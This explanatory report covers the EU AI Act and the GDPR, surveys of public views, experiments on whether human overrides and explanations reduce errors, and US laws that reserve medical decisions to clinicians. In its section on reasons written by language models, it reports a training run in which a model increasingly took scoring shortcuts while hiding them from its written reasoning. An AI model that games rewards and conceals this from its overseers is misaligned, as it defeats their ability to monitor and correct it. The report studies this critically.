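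Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result, which largely settled the doubt that Wachter and colleagues had raised. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. Sarah Meredith learned roughly this about her liver score from an online calculator.

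The court also dealt with trade secrets, which had kept Eric Loomis from learning how COMPAS weighed his answers. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The ruling doesn't require an interpretable model, but a post-hoc explanation may be too approximate to meet the court's standard.

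### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act reserves its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems, which it defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, law enforcement, the courts and access to essential services. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, and AI in products covered by those laws can be high-risk too. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer that uses it, such as a hospital or an employer.

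Four articles matter most here. Their current wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 15* and *Article 86* pages.

| Article | Who owes the duty, and to whom | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The provider, to the deployer | Instructions that state the system's accuracy and risks and, where applicable, how it can help explain its output | How much of the system's reasoning anyone must be able to follow |
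| 14, human oversight | The provider, to the people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it | How many decisions they must review |
| 15, accuracy | The provider | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, with the level and the measures used stated in the instructions | What level is appropriate |
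| 86, explanation | The deployer, to the person affected | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | How detailed the explanation must be |

The law requires accuracy as well as explanation and oversight, but Article 15 sets no minimum and doesn't require a system to do better than the people it replaces. A hiring program that is right 70 percent of the time might comply if that level counts as appropriate for its purpose. The provider must declare the figure to the employer, but this article doesn't require the employer to tell applicants. Article 15 also requires systems to "perform consistently", which means that their accuracy should remain steady over time, not that they must treat similar people alike.

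The duty on human oversight is more detailed. Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, including using a stop button. Article 26 tells deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law requires a separate human check of each result only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must then confirm the match, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. For other systems, overseers need the power to intervene, but this does not ensure that they will correct more errors than they cause.

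The duties on explanation are weaker than their reputation suggests. A black box can comply with Article 13 if the deployer can interpret its output well enough to use it properly. Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. A recruiter's involvement therefore doesn't remove the applicant's right to an explanation. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient whose cancer is missed by a diagnostic program can't use Article 86 if the program is high-risk only because it is a medical device. By coincidence, this resembles the preferences of the British jurors of 2019, most of whom gave up explanation for stroke diagnosis but not for recruitment.

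Much of what the articles leave open will depend on technical standards. European standardisation bodies draft these at the Commission's request, and experts from companies do much of the work. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. People whom few voters have heard of therefore help decide what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice.

### A right that began before the duties that support it

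The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law by the European Parliament and Council of the EU that has been in force since 27 July 2026, also cites delays in setting up national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than expected. The law didn't change the AI Act's core obligations, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The dates are now as follows.

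| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 to 15 for Annex III systems, such as hiring programs |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13 to 15 for Annex I systems, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The Act's requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The right to an explanation therefore began sixteen months before providers must give deployers the information they may need to provide one. The right may be of little use until then, because Article 86 applies to high-risk systems and the omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that no system legally belongs to that category yet.

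The treatment of older systems may matter more in the long run. If a high-risk system is already in use before the new dates, the Act will apply to its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design does not change, but private companies have no such deadline. An employer that installs a hiring program in November 2027 and does not change its design might never have to meet these requirements, though the GDPR would still apply.

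The omnibus also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support employees who work with AI in learning about it, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. The Commission may also limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products such as medical devices where product law already gives equivalent protection.

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and clarifying that a contract can justify an automated decision even where a human could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed these changes, and in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) it welcomed a compromise text circulating among member states that appeared to drop them. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of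 the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would next negotiate with Parliament and the Commission.

The original proposal would also let organisations refuse data requests under Article 15 if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect workers who request data to dispute how a company treats them, as Uber drivers have done. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found that the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

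### The expert group and what Parliament added

Some of these duties are older than the current debate about AI, so specialists in AI ethics can't have invented them. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 extended the idea to other significant decisions and let people ask about the logic behind such decisions. The GDPR kept both rights.

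The AI Act's duties owe more to experts. In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities, civil society and other organisations. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in 2019 that only four members were ethicists and that industry was the most heavily represented. With that membership, the group is very unlikely to have imposed moral philosophers' priorities on everyone else.

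Its guidelines of April 2019 set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

Three of these correspond closely to Articles 13, 14 and 15. The group discussed accuracy under technical robustness and safety rather than listing it separately. It acknowledged that making a system more explainable might reduce its accuracy, and asked developers to consider and document such trade-offs. Neither the group nor the Act ranks one property above the other.

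The Commission's April 2021 draft included the duties on transparency, oversight and accuracy, but gave the people affected no right to an explanation. Parliament added one in June 2023, which would have entitled people to learn the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data. The final Article 86 changed "main parameters" to "main elements" and dropped the reference to input data. Similarly, Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text of the GDPR, but the negotiators moved it to Recital 71.

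In both laws, elected politicians pressed for the right to an explanation, and the final text gave people less than Parliament had asked for. This is evidence against the idea that experts forced explanation on an uninterested public, but it is not very strong, because members of Parliament also listen to advocacy groups and academics, and few voters choose a candidate over a clause about automated decisions. Professionals had a larger role in shaping the duties on oversight and accuracy, though that does not show whether particular professions gain from them.

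### Where ordinary citizens had a say

Members of the public could comment at several stages. More than 500 people and organisations responded to the expert group's draft guidelines. In 2020 the Commission received 1,215 responses to a white paper that proposed legal requirements for high-risk AI, including accuracy and human oversight.

| Who responded to the white paper | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
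| Individuals | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society groups and trade unions | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

Individuals were the largest group of respondents, but they had chosen to answer a technical consultation and probably knew more about AI than most people, so their views can't be assumed to represent those of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. Companies and business associations sent almost as many responses and could describe in much more detail what the rules would cost them.

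The Conference on the Future of Europe came closer to a citizens' jury. In 2021 and 2022, it brought together 800 randomly selected people in four panels to discuss topics from health to migration. Its final proposals, agreed by citizens and politicians, called for human oversight and transparency in the use of AI. Parliament cited them when it adopted its position on the AI Act. However, the Commission's draft had included both requirements for a year before the proposals were published, so the citizens were endorsing requirements that the Commission had already drafted. They also had far less time to discuss AI than the British jurors of 2019.

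Organisations that have to comply with the Act had more opportunities than people affected by AI decisions to influence the 2026 postponement. The European Commission lists a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" in which stakeholders described their experience of implementing the Act, and a panel of small and medium-sized companies. It names no equivalent panel of job applicants, patients or defendants. The focus on companies makes some sense for a law about deadlines and paperwork, which they know most about, but delaying the duties also affects people who would have benefited from them sooner.

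During these stages, officials never asked a representative group how much accuracy it would give up for explanation or oversight. Finding out whether the requirements match public opinion therefore requires surveys that had no part in making the law.

### How Germans weighed seven principles

In March 2021, a month before the Commission published its draft, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, tested principles much like those of the expert group. They asked Germans to imagine an AI system that flags possible tax fraud. The 1,099 respondents in the analysis each rated eight versions of the system from 1 to 7. A green tick or red cross showed whether a version had each of seven features. The table gives the average effect of a tick on the rating, and each feature's share of the total.

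| Feature | Effect on rating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tax authority is fully responsible for false accusations | +0.80 | 19% |
| No group suffers systematic discrimination | +0.66 | 15% |
| Security against hackers is up to date | +0.66 | 15% |
| The system uses only the data it needs | +0.66 | 15% |
| The system makes almost no errors | +0.64 | 15% |
| Everyone it flags gets an understandable explanation | +0.57 | 13% |
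| No human supervises it | +0.32 | 7% |

Responsibility came first, as it had for Danish patients, and accuracy came slightly ahead of explanation. None of the first six features mattered much more than the others. A law that requires all of them seems to fit these answers better than one that focuses on any single feature.

In the last row, people on average gave higher ratings to systems without human supervision, which appears to contradict Article 14. This result probably reflects the survey's design more than people's views on supervision, although Kieslich and colleagues had expected that some people might prefer unsupervised systems because a tax inspector can be biased or corrupt. Only one of the eight versions had all seven ticks. The averages published for different groups of respondents imply that it scored about 5.3, while the other seven scored between 2.6 and 3.1. Many people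 evidently liked the system that offered every protection and disliked the others.

That version was also unsupervised, and no version combined the other six features with a human supervisor. The calculation therefore attributes part of its popularity to each of its features, including "no human supervision", even if respondents didn't care about supervision or would have preferred it. The other three unsupervised versions scored about 2.6 on average, compared with 3.0 for the four supervised ones, but they also offered fewer of the other protections, so this comparison doesn't show whether respondents wanted supervision. The survey therefore doesn't show that Germans want tax investigations without human supervision. The same problem may make the other six features look more equal than they are.

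The averages also conceal large differences between people. The researchers sorted respondents into five groups by how they had rated the systems.

| Group | Share | What raised their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically concerned | 31% | All the features about equally |
| Indifferent | 24% | Nothing very much |
| Safety concerned | 15% | Privacy, security and responsibility |
| Fairness concerned | 15% | Fairness, accuracy and responsibility |
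| Human in the loop | 14% | Human supervision |

About one German in seven cared almost only about human supervision. This group tended to be older and less educated, and trusted AI less than most others did. The group that put fairness and accuracy first was the youngest and best educated, and trusted AI most. So demand for oversight extends beyond professionals, and in this survey it was, if anything, strongest among people unlikely to sit on an expert group.

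The indifferent group may be larger than the table shows. The researchers left out 104 people who gave all eight systems the same rating, because the method can't detect preferences in identical ratings. If these people were indifferent too, the group would make up about 31 percent of respondents.

### Support for regulation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people about AI regulation in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries (Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States) strongly agreed that AI requires regulation. They then compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether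 they applied nationally or internationally.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. German respondents, the only ones from an EU country, shared all three preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach comes closest to what people want.

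The preference for government wasn't universal. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents overall also had no clear preference when asked about AI in the workplace, which includes hiring. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, and favoured government more strongly. If these people resemble those who write AI rules, the public may want more protection than the rule-makers do, but care less about who provides it.

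This is good evidence of support for regulation, but not for any of the duties in Articles 13 to 15 or 86, because none of the proposals mentioned explanation, accuracy or a person who can override a system. "Public oversight" in this survey means that a government writes the rules, whereas Article 14 is about someone watching a particular system at work. Respondents who chose safety every time might still disagree about whether they want strict testing before a hiring program goes on sale or explanations afterwards.

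The results may be awkward for the EU's approach. People who support the AI Act because a public authority wrote it might support it less if they knew how much of its detail depends on standardisation bodies in which company experts are prominent.

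## What human overrides and explanations do to errors

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to let people override them. In the liver survey, respondents ranked accuracy first, but 87.2 percent also wanted a committee that could override the system. Overrides improve accuracy if they correct more errors than they introduce. Experts often defend explanations on similar grounds, saying they help a doctor or judge notice when a system is wrong. Researchers have tested whether overrides and explanations have these benefits, and the results are mostly discouraging.

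### When an override raises accuracy

A good system produces far more right outputs than wrong ones, so reviewers who overturn a small share of the right ones can add more errors than they remove, even if they correct many of the wrong ones. The table shows three invented cases, each with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Good system, hasty reviewer | Poor system, hasty reviewer |
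|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Right outputs overturned | 45 of 900 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Accuracy after review | 91.5% | 87% | 81% |

The hasty reviewer behaves in the same way with both systems, but makes the good one worse and the poor one better.

Suppose a system is right a share *a* of the time, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs and overturns a share *f* of its right ones. Accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, so review improves accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Reviewers therefore need to become more discerning as systems improve. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, and if it is right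 99 percent of the time, more than 99 times as likely.

A reviewer is most likely to correct more errors than they introduce when they have information the system lacks, such as how ill a patient looks. Even a hasty reviewer who introduces more errors than they correct may be worth having if, for example, a hospital would accept 90 unnecessary scans to catch 60 missed cancers. Errors corrected and introduced can't be compared this way when allocating donor livers, because nobody can count the wrong decisions.

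### Reviewers in experiments and public offices

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how well American high school students had done in a maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose whether to get a prediction from a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were about equally accurate. Some had to accept the prediction, while others could adjust it.

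Participants who had to accept the model's prediction unchanged chose to use the model 66 percent of the time. Those who could adjust the prediction chose it 73 percent of the time and were more confident in their answers. But their adjustments slightly raised the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, even though they earned more for accurate predictions. They were also slightly less likely to adjust the predictions with the largest errors (60 percent) than the rest (64 percent).

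These reviewers had the same information as the model and never learned whether their adjustments had helped. If a profile led to a wrong prediction from the model, it probably misled the reviewers too. A doctor who can examine the patient has additional information, so the experiment is stronger evidence against oversight by people who have only the model's inputs than against oversight by people who can learn more about the case.

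*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) found that most research contradicts lawmakers' usual assumption that people can oversee algorithms as policies expect. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents the paper reviewed, twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

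American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores that favour release and detain the defendant. Green counts this as harmful, but a higher detention rate doesn't show that judges made more errors, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Green also cites a finding that judges often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, a practice that is harder to defend.

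In one counterexample, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green does not expect training to make this the norm. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than their original job.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better than the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 when the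 AI was better.

One of the experiments shows why. Its AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People working alone correctly judged 55 percent of the reviews and 81 percent of the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69 percent on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90 percent on the birds, better than either people or the AI alone. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, but only people who knew something about the subject judged its answers well enough to improve on it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

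The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers rather than professionals. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the human and the AI each did the part they were better at. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

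### Doctors with AI, doctors without it, and AI alone

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores. Three later studies found larger benefits.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and pointed out where they disagreed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases and showed half of the doctors suggestions from GPT-5. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 doctors answer multiple-choice questions about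 skin disease, first alone and then with CORA, an assistant that cites its sources.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because the first two studies also gave points for reasoning and next steps while the others counted right answers. AI alone did best in every row, although in the study by Everett and colleagues its lead over the assisted doctors could have been due to chance. The last figure in the table is calculated from the study's counts, which imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions.

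The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (34 percent), and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10 percent). They were therefore about three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on CORA, they would have had to be more than seven times as likely, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

The kidney specialists erred mainly by rejecting good advice. GPT-5 suggested the correct diagnosis in 178 cases that they had initially got wrong, and they adopted it in only 85. They gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in only one of 69 cases. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance among heart specialists. The AI identified all 100 severe cases of a heart valve disease from ultrasound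 scans, but the five cardiologists who used it diagnosed the disease no better than without it. They were faster and more consistent with one another when they used it. One of the researchers works at Echo IQ, which develops AI for such scans.

In these trials, doctors with AI usually make fewer errors than doctors working alone. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI raised doctors' accuracy by 21 percentage points over internet search alone. But a doctor with the final say may make more errors than an accurate AI working alone. Most of these doctors, however, worked from tidy written cases that gave them no information the AI lacked. In a real clinic, someone has to examine the patient and decide which questions to ask, and what the doctor learns could make overrides more accurate. But developers have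 since released better models, which are harder for doctors to improve on.

Mistaken advice can also do more damage when people see it before forming their own view. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found this when participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI. This suggests asking reviewers to commit to an answer first, which Green also considers promising. But the doctors in the study by Everett and colleagues chose final diagnoses and next steps better when the AI went first. The results probably differ because the doctors' AI was usually right. Deciding first protects people from a system's errors but also makes them more likely to keep their own.

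### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Understanding why a system reached its output might help a reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested this with 300 online participants in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using the Florida data from the COMPAS dispute, and half predicted whether people had high or low incomes. In each task, one group had no help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a short rule giving the facts that were enough to produce it.

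Seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate about income but not about reoffending. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy on either. People were more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot errors, but explanations didn't improve it. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions did better than the AI, and ten of those 14 saw no explanation. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations in their much larger set of results.

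Explanations can make errors harder to catch. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

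In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues offered a reason for such failures. When a program diagnoses pneumonia and highlights part of a chest X-ray, the highlighting shows which area affected the diagnosis but not what in that area mattered. It could have been cloudy lung tissue or an irrelevant mark. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves, so the highlighting reassures them whether or not the diagnosis is right. Ghassemi and her colleagues thought that post-hoc explanations like this could help developers find faults in a system, but that hospitals should rely on thorough testing rather than on explanations of individual diagnoses.

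The experiments in which explanations did help partly support this division. Alufaisan and colleagues cite one in which explanations helped people choose the more accurate of two systems, and another in which short rules helped people predict what a system would do faster and more accurately. Both skills are useful to someone buying or auditing a system, but they are different from knowing whether the system is right about a particular patient.

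Citations may be more useful for individual cases because a doctor can check them. In the dermatology study, CORA was right more often when doctors judged that at least one source supported its answer (about 92.9 percent of questions) than when they did not (about 65.8 percent). When doctors started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9 percent of cases if a source seemed to support it, and in 34 percent if none did.

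The same trust did harm when CORA was wrong. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the supporting sources, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Overall, when a source seemed to support CORA, doctors corrected 93 wrong answers and gave up 15 right ones, a net gain that would still have left 15 patients worse off if the cases had been real.

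### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write reasons for their own answers, and many also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not accurately record how the model reached its conclusion, because the model generates it the same way it generates the answer, and training can change what it includes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this happened in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent,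 while terms associated with them in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning seems to have caused the omissions.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better, when it was probably behaving worse. The run did not involve decisions about people, but a similar problem could arise in hiring. If a developer penalised a screening model for mentioning applicants' ages, the model might stop mentioning age but still use it. A law that requires clear and acceptable reasons could encourage this kind of training. A model's own account of its decision may also fall short of the explanation that the EU's Court of Justice requires.

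A highlighted area on an X-ray may be too vague to help, whereas a language model's reasons can be specific and persuasive but incomplete. They are still useful when a reader can check them independently. If a model writes that a patient's kidneys are failing, a doctor can look at the blood tests. But confirming every stated reason would not reveal one that the model left out. To find an omitted reason, an auditor could change a single fact, such as an applicant's age, and see whether the decision changes.

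### Appeal, responsibility and dignity

People may have reasons to want an override or an explanation even if neither reduces errors overall, including the chance to appeal. In an appeal, unlike in routine review, the person affected can supply facts the system never had, such as the reason for a two-year gap in a job applicant's record. Appeals may also be more accurate than routine overrides. Suppose a system is right in 90 percent of all decisions but in only 60 percent of those that people appeal. A reviewer of all decisions improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a right one. For a reviewer who handles only appeals, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. However, Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a remedy may come only after the harm.

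Responsibility was the top priority in the Danish survey, where patients wanted it to rest with a physician. But whoever has the final say can be blamed for faults they could not have prevented. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use such an unreliable system. Making a doctor or police officer responsible is fair only if they have the time and information to check the system, and it should not excuse the people who bought the system.

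Dignity is harder to measure. Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, even though human adjustments had made the predictions in the same experiment less accurate. The participants may not have known this, or they may have been willing to give up some accuracy to keep a person involved. Giving up accuracy would be reasonable for someone who finds it degrading to have a machine alone decide about her. In the dermatology study, letting doctors decide led to about five more wrong answers per 100 than following CORA would have. A patient might accept those extra errors to have a doctor consider her case properly, but she would have little reason to accept them if the doctor signs the output without reading it.

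## Laws that reserve medical decisions to physicians: public value or professional interest

Some laws require a clinician to make medical decisions, and physicians' associations campaign for such laws, even though a doctor who can override an accurate system may make its decisions worse. The associations may be protecting patients, their members' work or both. Two American cases help to separate these motives. California bars insurers from letting AI refuse care, and Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions.

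### What a theory of professional territory predicts

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competing for "jurisdiction", or recognised control over a kind of work. A profession gains jurisdiction by persuading legislators, the public and employers that a problem calls for its knowledge. Psychiatrists, for example, took over much of the clergy's counselling of unhappy people. Abbott also observed that professions often hand routine tasks to others while keeping control of diagnosis and difficult cases.

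The professional-interest theory predicts that physicians will welcome software that drafts their notes and resist software that replaces their judgement. But someone who cared only about patients might do the same, so it takes other questions to tell the two motives apart.

| Question | If the aim is to protect territory | If the aim is to protect patients |
|---|---|---|
| Who may check the system? | Members of the profession | Anyone competent to do it |
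| Would good results change the demand? | No | Yes, once the evidence is strong enough |
| Who else supports the rule? | Mainly groups that gain from it | Patient and consumer groups too |
| Does the profession accept similar checks on its own work? | No | Yes |

A group can have both aims, so its answers may be mixed.

### California's law on insurers' decisions

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) lets them use AI in this process, but the AI itself may not deny, delay or modify care. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The AI can't rely solely on data about groups,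 and insurers must periodically review its performance and revise it to improve accuracy.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act changed less than its name suggests. The state already allowed only qualified clinicians to refuse care as unnecessary, and it required insurers to give patients written clinical reasons for a refusal. The new law makes clear that software can't take the clinician's place.

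The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians according to Senator Josh Becker's office, promoted the bill as its outside sponsor. Becker, who introduced the bill, cited reports of automated tools wrongly refusing care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) describes a lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off elderly patients' rehabilitation. The medical association argued that a clinician should have the final say because AI tools may rely on outdated or biased data.

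Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They wrote that health professionals already monitored these tools and that patients' doctors could already take disputes to an independent medical review. They objected mainly to a requirement that the reviewer have the same specialty as the doctor requesting the treatment, or a similar one, which they said would add costs. The final law does not include this requirement.

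By the tests above, the evidence is mixed. The law lets qualified professionals other than physicians make the decisions, while the dropped rule on specialties would have been narrower. Nine of the ten registered supporters were health organisations or trade groups. The tenth, Oakland Privacy, had no obvious professional stake, but none of the ten was a patients' group. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none, which suggests it was popular with politicians but isn't evidence of why.

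Abbott's theory may also leave out the physicians' main interest here. The clinicians who review claims work for insurers, while most of the association's members treat patients and lose time or income when an insurer refuses to pay. Patients share that interest only when the treatment would help them, and they pay for unnecessary care through higher premiums.

The association's next campaign supports this reading. The association sponsored SB 306, another Becker bill, which reduces insurers' checks on treatments. In *Governor Signs Legislation to Streamline Critical Healthcare Access*, Senator Josh Becker's office defends the law as sparing doctors paperwork for "treatments that nearly always get approved anyway". If the association valued clinical review of every decision for its own sake, it would have had a reason to keep those checks. Its two positions are more consistent with defending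 the treating doctor's decision against the insurer, whether the insurer reviews it with software or a physician.

A clinician's signature may not protect patients much either. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 refusals, which Cigna disputed. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the individual case, so a review that brief would presumably break the law, but a regulator would have to learn of it before enforcing the law.

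### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. Mello (2026) explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract. Fortune (2026) reported that officials hoped to reduce costs and stop patients from running out of medicine, particularly in rural areas.

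The system can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. It must ask about side effects, allergies and whether the medicine still works, and refer complicated cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. A physician first approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and eventually checks only a random sample. Each phase must prove safe before the next begins.

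Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. It also gives percentages from the first five months, which the table shows as results per 1,000 requests.

| What the AI recommended | What physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renewal | The first wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
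| Renewal | Neither approved it on the information available | 22 |
| Referral to a physician | The referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Referral to a physician | The AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first physician to review the renewals recommended by Doctronic's system agreed with 91 percent of them (655 of 720). At least one physician approved 97 percent (698), but this is a less fair measure because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second physician might also have objected to some of the other 655.

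The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. A physician and a program can also agree because both missed the same side effect. Without a comparison group of ordinary renewals, some of which busy doctors may approve at a glance, the figures can't show whether patients are safer or less safe than before. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

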